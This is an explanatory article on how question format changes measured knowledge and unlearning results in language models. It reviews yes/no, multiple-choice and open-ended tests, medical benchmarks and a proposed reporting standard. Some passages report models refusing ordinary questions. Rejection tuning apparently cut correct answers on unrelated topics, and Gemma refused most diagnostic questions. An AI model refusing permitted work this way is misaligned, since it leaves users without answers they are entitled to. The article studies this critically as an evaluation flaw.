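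| Test | Original model | WHP+ | DF-MCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, overlap with correct answer | 53.0% | 21.0% | 10.7% |
| Open-ended, refusals | 0% | 9.2% | 92.7% |
| Yes/no, true items correct | 100% | 100% | 77.6% |
| Yes/no, false items correct (wrong answers from the WHP+ training text) | 69.6% | 0% | 41.9% |
| Yes/no, false items correct (other wrong answers) | 52.3% | 0% | 34.5% |
| Multiple choice with five options | 74.3% | 36.7% | 18.9% |

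After WHP+, the model answered "yes" to every yes/no question about the targets. It would therefore score 100% on a test with only true items, as if it had forgotten nothing, and 50% on a balanced test, as if it had forgotten everything. These answers provide no evidence of whether the knowledge was removed, although Sun and colleagues treat the 100% on true items as a failure to remove it.

The multiple-choice result is better evidence that the model retained some facts, because the average score of 36.7% is well above the 20% expected from guessing. But scores varied widely between pairs of people. The model scored 72% on one pair, higher than the original model's 49%, and about 20% on two others.

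Across different learning rates and amounts of training text, the versions of WHP+ that were better at removing the right answer from open-ended responses also tended to say "yes" more often (a correlation of 0.84). A developer who tuned WHP+ using only open-ended questions would therefore tend to choose a version that agrees with any claim about the target.

DF-MCQ did better, partly because its training directly targets even probabilities on multiple-choice questions and Sun and colleagues adjusted the learning rate until the model refused to write about the person. The yes/no questions are a more independent test. When told it had to answer, the model said "yes" to 78% of the true items and to between 58% and 66% of the false ones. The model may retain some of the facts, or the difference could be luck, since there were only 23 true items.

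Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, found that the effect of unlearning depends heavily on how the training text presents a fact. They made models forget facts about 200 famous people and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell in each format. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Method | Open-ended | Fill-in-the-blank | Multiple choice | Open-ended, spelled out character by character |
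|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection tuning | −58% | −34% | −6% | −19% |
| Gradient ascent | −42% | −49% | −20% | −15% |
| Concept redirection | −71% | −60% | −25% | −29% |

Rejection tuning trains the model to decline questions about the person, and it works best on the kind of question used in training. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of passages about the person, so it works on both open-ended and fill-in-the-blank questions. But it suppresses words such as "1947", and in a multiple-choice test the model can still give that answer by writing "A". Ye and colleagues devised concept redirection, which edits the weights so that the model processes one name, such as Stephen King, as if it were another. It had the largest effect in every format here, though it too was much weaker on multiple choice.

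Some of the difference between formats comes from guessing, because a model that knows nothing still assigns the correct letter some probability. If the questions had four options, that would be about 25%. Rejection tuning lowered the probability from 71.5% to 67.4%, which would be about 9% of the possible fall to 25%, so correcting for guessing hardly narrows the gap with open-ended questions.

Rejection tuning also lowered the probability of correct answers to open-ended questions about other topics by 48%. Much of its apparent success was therefore a general reluctance to answer questions. Tests of general ability could easily miss this damage. Scores on MMLU and TruthfulQA, both multiple choice, hardly changed, while scores on the open-ended TriviaQA fell considerably.

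Similar problems arise with scientific claims. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) wrote multiple-choice, true/false, fill-in-the-blank and assertion-and-reason questions about claims from research papers, including retracted ones. They split the questions into two sets covering the same claims, trained a model to forget one set and tested it on both.

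They conclude that forgetting stayed mostly within the set used in training. In one typical case, OLMo-3-7B's accuracy on computer science claims fell from 94% to 58% on the trained set and only from 89% to 88% on the other. In one exception, the same model unlearned the second set of questions about retracted papers, and its accuracy fell from 85% to 44% on that set and from 88% to 55% on the first. The two sets may differ in wording as much as in format, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of format.

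Accuracy fell more on true/false questions than on multiple-choice ones. Paul and colleagues tried 50 open-ended questions on one unlearned model and found that the correct answers had become less probable, which suggests that some forgetting carried over to that format. They don't report a comparison with open-ended questions about other claims, so general damage to the model could have contributed.

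A low score in one format doesn't prove that unlearning worked. The PersonaQA models were close to chance on yes/no questions without any unlearning. If someone had tried to remove those facts and tested only with yes/no questions, even a method that did nothing would have seemed successful. An unlearning test therefore needs scores in every format from before and after unlearning.

### Scoring letters or answer texts

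Even within multiple choice, the verdict can depend on how researchers read the answer. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, compare two common methods. One shows the model the question q with its options and picks the most probable letter:

$$\arg\max_{\ell \in \{A,B,C,D\}} P(\ell \mid q, \text{options})$$

The other shows only the question and picks the option whose text has the highest average log-probability per token:

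$$\arg\max_{a \in \{a_1,\ldots,a_4\}} \frac{1}{|a|}\log P(a \mid q)$$

Here |a| is the number of tokens in option a. For the question about Maria Silva, letter scoring checks whether the model picks "B" from a list that includes hockey. Text scoring checks whether "hockey" is more probable than three other sports when the model hasn't seen the list. Text scoring is therefore closer to recall and to the KR-Test.

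Feng and colleagues took models that had unlearned hazardous biology and briefly fine-tuned them on other material to see whether the knowledge would return. Accuracy recovered to about its original level when they scored answer letters, but not when they scored answer texts, especially in models unlearned with negative preference optimization. Depending on whether they used only letters or only texts, researchers would conclude that the knowledge had been there all along or that it was mostly gone.

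The choice of question style can also change which unlearning method looks better. In a separate test, the researchers measured how easily a short added prompt could bring back the right answer. Two methods made this slightly harder than in the original model when the model had to choose a letter, but when it had to write out the answer, one method made it harder and the other made it easier.

Feng and colleagues recommend publishing a cross-format leakage matrix, which shows how much supposedly forgotten information each model still gives in each format. They argue that a model hasn't unlearned a fact if it can still provide it in another format. This standard is demanding but fits the purpose of unlearning, since a user who wants the information can rephrase the question.

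### Fine-tuned medical models

Developers often fine-tune models for medicine and report their accuracy on multiple-choice exams. *ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on seven versions of exam questions. One version was the standard question and another was open-ended. The other five moved the correct option to D, removed the option letters, replaced the letters with Roman numerals, asked for the three incorrect options, or replaced the correct option with "None of the provided options".

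GPT-5-mini was the most reliable model. Its accuracy averaged 84.4% over the seven versions, but it got only 58.0% of the questions right in all of them. If its errors had been independent across versions, that share would have been about 30%, so many of the errors must have been on the same questions. Most of the drop from 84.4% to 58.0% comes from the version in which the correct option was "None of the provided options". GPT-5-mini scored only 64% on that version, so it couldn't have got more than 64% of the questions right in all seven. The 58.0% therefore mainly reflects trouble recognising that the answer is missing, and to a lesser extent the other changes in format.

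Average accuracy and reliability can also lead to different conclusions about fine-tuning. The table compares three general models with their medical versions:

| General model → medical version | Average accuracy | Correct in all seven versions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B → Llama3-Med42-8B | 55.1% → 58.0% | 8.9% → 12.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini → MediPhi-3.8B | 57.1% → 54.9% | 14.8% → 11.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B → MedGemma-4B | 48.6% → 52.1% | 6.3% → 3.3% |

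MedGemma was more accurate than Gemma on average, but it answered all versions of a question correctly only about half as often. Cocchieri and colleagues conclude that medical training does not improve reliability, which is true of two of the three pairs.

The standard guessing baseline also turned out to be too low. Three leading models typically scored 40% to 50% when they saw only the answer options and not the questions, while a random choice from four options would score 25%. When an item counted as correct only if the model got all six multiple-choice versions right, scores fell below 10%, so this rule filtered out most of the guesses.

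Small models often did better on open-ended questions than on multiple-choice ones, and the PersonaQA gap also favored open-ended questions. However, ReMedQA excludes yes/no exam questions because they don't convert well into open-ended ones, so even its seven versions wouldn't have tested the yes/no format that the PersonaQA models failed.

*Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?* (McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the wording of a yes/no or two-option question can matter when models assess medical images. The researchers tested two general vision-language models, which accept both images and text, and their medical versions on four diagnostic tasks. Each task had 100 images, half of them showing disease. The researchers used six wordings, each with and without an instruction to answer in one word, for a total of 12 prompts and 19,200 responses.

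On chest X-rays, MedGemma diagnosed 56% of images correctly when "Pneumonia" was option A and 75% when it was option B. Gemma, the general version, also got 56% right with "Pneumonia" as option A, but only 15% when asked directly whether the image contained pneumonia. It refused to answer the direct question 84% of the time and was right in 15 of the 16 cases where it did answer. It scored worse than guessing because refusals were counted as errors.

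LLaVA-Med called every X-ray healthy when given lettered options and every X-ray diseased when asked a question. Half the X-rays were diseased, so its accuracy was exactly 50% with all six wordings. The reversal can be seen only from its F1 scores, which combine how many diseased images a model finds with how often its positive diagnoses are right. They were 0 for the two lettered prompts and 67 for the other four.

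Answer length also mattered. Without the one-word instruction, MedGemma's average accuracy over the four tasks fell from 68% to 36%, mainly because it refused far more often. McLaughlin and colleagues then had the models write long descriptions of the images and asked GPT-5.1 to diagnose from the text alone. This raised Gemma's F1 score for skin cancer by 23 points to 65. They interpret the gain as recovering some of the information that short answers had suppressed. But a model that called every image cancerous would score 67, so part of the gain may come from diagnosing cancer more often.

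The study shows that the measured benefit of fine-tuning can depend on wording that a benchmark's designers may have chosen almost arbitrarily. It doesn't show that medical facts are stored in a brittle way, because its models had to interpret an image, whereas the PersonaQA models had to retrieve a fact from their weights.

### When one format is enough

Single-format tests have advantages. The KR-Test needs only two passes through the model per item and works on models that can't yet follow instructions, so developers can run it throughout training. An open-ended test would be slower, and a poor score early in training might only mean that the model hadn't learned to answer questions.

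Using one format also makes results easier to compare. If a laboratory has asked the same multiple-choice questions for three years and then changes the format, it can't compare the new scores directly with the old ones. Many questions don't convert well to other formats. Liu and colleagues had to discard most of the questions they started with, so a test in several formats may cover a narrower set of facts than the original.

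A product may use only one question format. A tool that labels claims as true or false needs a good true/false score, and whether the model could also produce the facts unaided matters little. Open-ended accuracy would matter more for a chatbot that answers customers' questions, but customers also ask yes/no questions. Someone who asks "What is your returns period?" may follow up with "So it's 30 days?"

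Saving compute is a weaker reason to use only one question style when the facts are implanted. A dataset like PersonaQA has 600 facts. Asking one open-ended question, one multiple-choice question and two yes/no questions about each takes 2,400 questions, or 7,200 with three paraphrases of each. The answers are only a few words long. For comparison, the PersonaQA models processed 150,000 texts in training, counting repeats. A reasonable compromise is to use one quick test during training and several formats at the end.

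A single-format score is also less misleading if its description names the format. If a test shows that a model answers 80% of open-ended questions about a group of people correctly, saying that the model "knows 80% of these facts" suggests that it would also do well on other types of questions, which the test didn't include.

### A minimum report

Most of the mistakes described above would be visible in a fairly short report. It would need five things:

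| What to report | Mistake it would prevent |
|---|---|
| Accuracy in each format, beside the score that guessing earns there | Treating 45% on medical multiple choice as knowledge when models score that without seeing the question |
| Results for true and false items separately | Mistaking a model that always says "yes" for one that has forgotten everything, or nothing |
| The share of facts the model gets right in every format | Missing that MedGemma became less reliable while its average accuracy rose |
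| The same test on control questions and on the model before training | Crediting unlearning for a weakness that was already there |
| The exact prompt, the scoring method and the number of refusals | Comparing letter scores with text scores, or counting refusals as wrong diagnoses |

For the third item, a model should get credit for the yes/no format only if it answers both versions of the question correctly, accepting hockey for Maria Silva and rejecting cricket. A model that guesses will pass 25% of facts this way, and one that always says "yes" will pass none. Suppose two models each recall 80% of their facts in the open-ended format, so their open-ended scores are the same. If one guesses on yes/no questions, it will pass both formats on about 20% of facts. If the other uses the facts it recalls to answer yes/no questions, it will pass both on about 80%.

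The control questions should cover facts left out of training, well-known facts in the same wording, and implanted facts stated in the prompt. Benchmarks should also report the number of facts and the uncertainty of each score. In the unlearning test by Sun and colleagues, the 23 true items were enough to show that one model always answered "yes", but too few to show whether the other still had a trace of the facts.

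An unlearning report needs the same figures, but the most important is the highest score relative to its guessing baseline. If a model scores at chance on open-ended and yes/no questions but well above chance on multiple choice, anyone who can list a few plausible answers may still be able to extract the fact.
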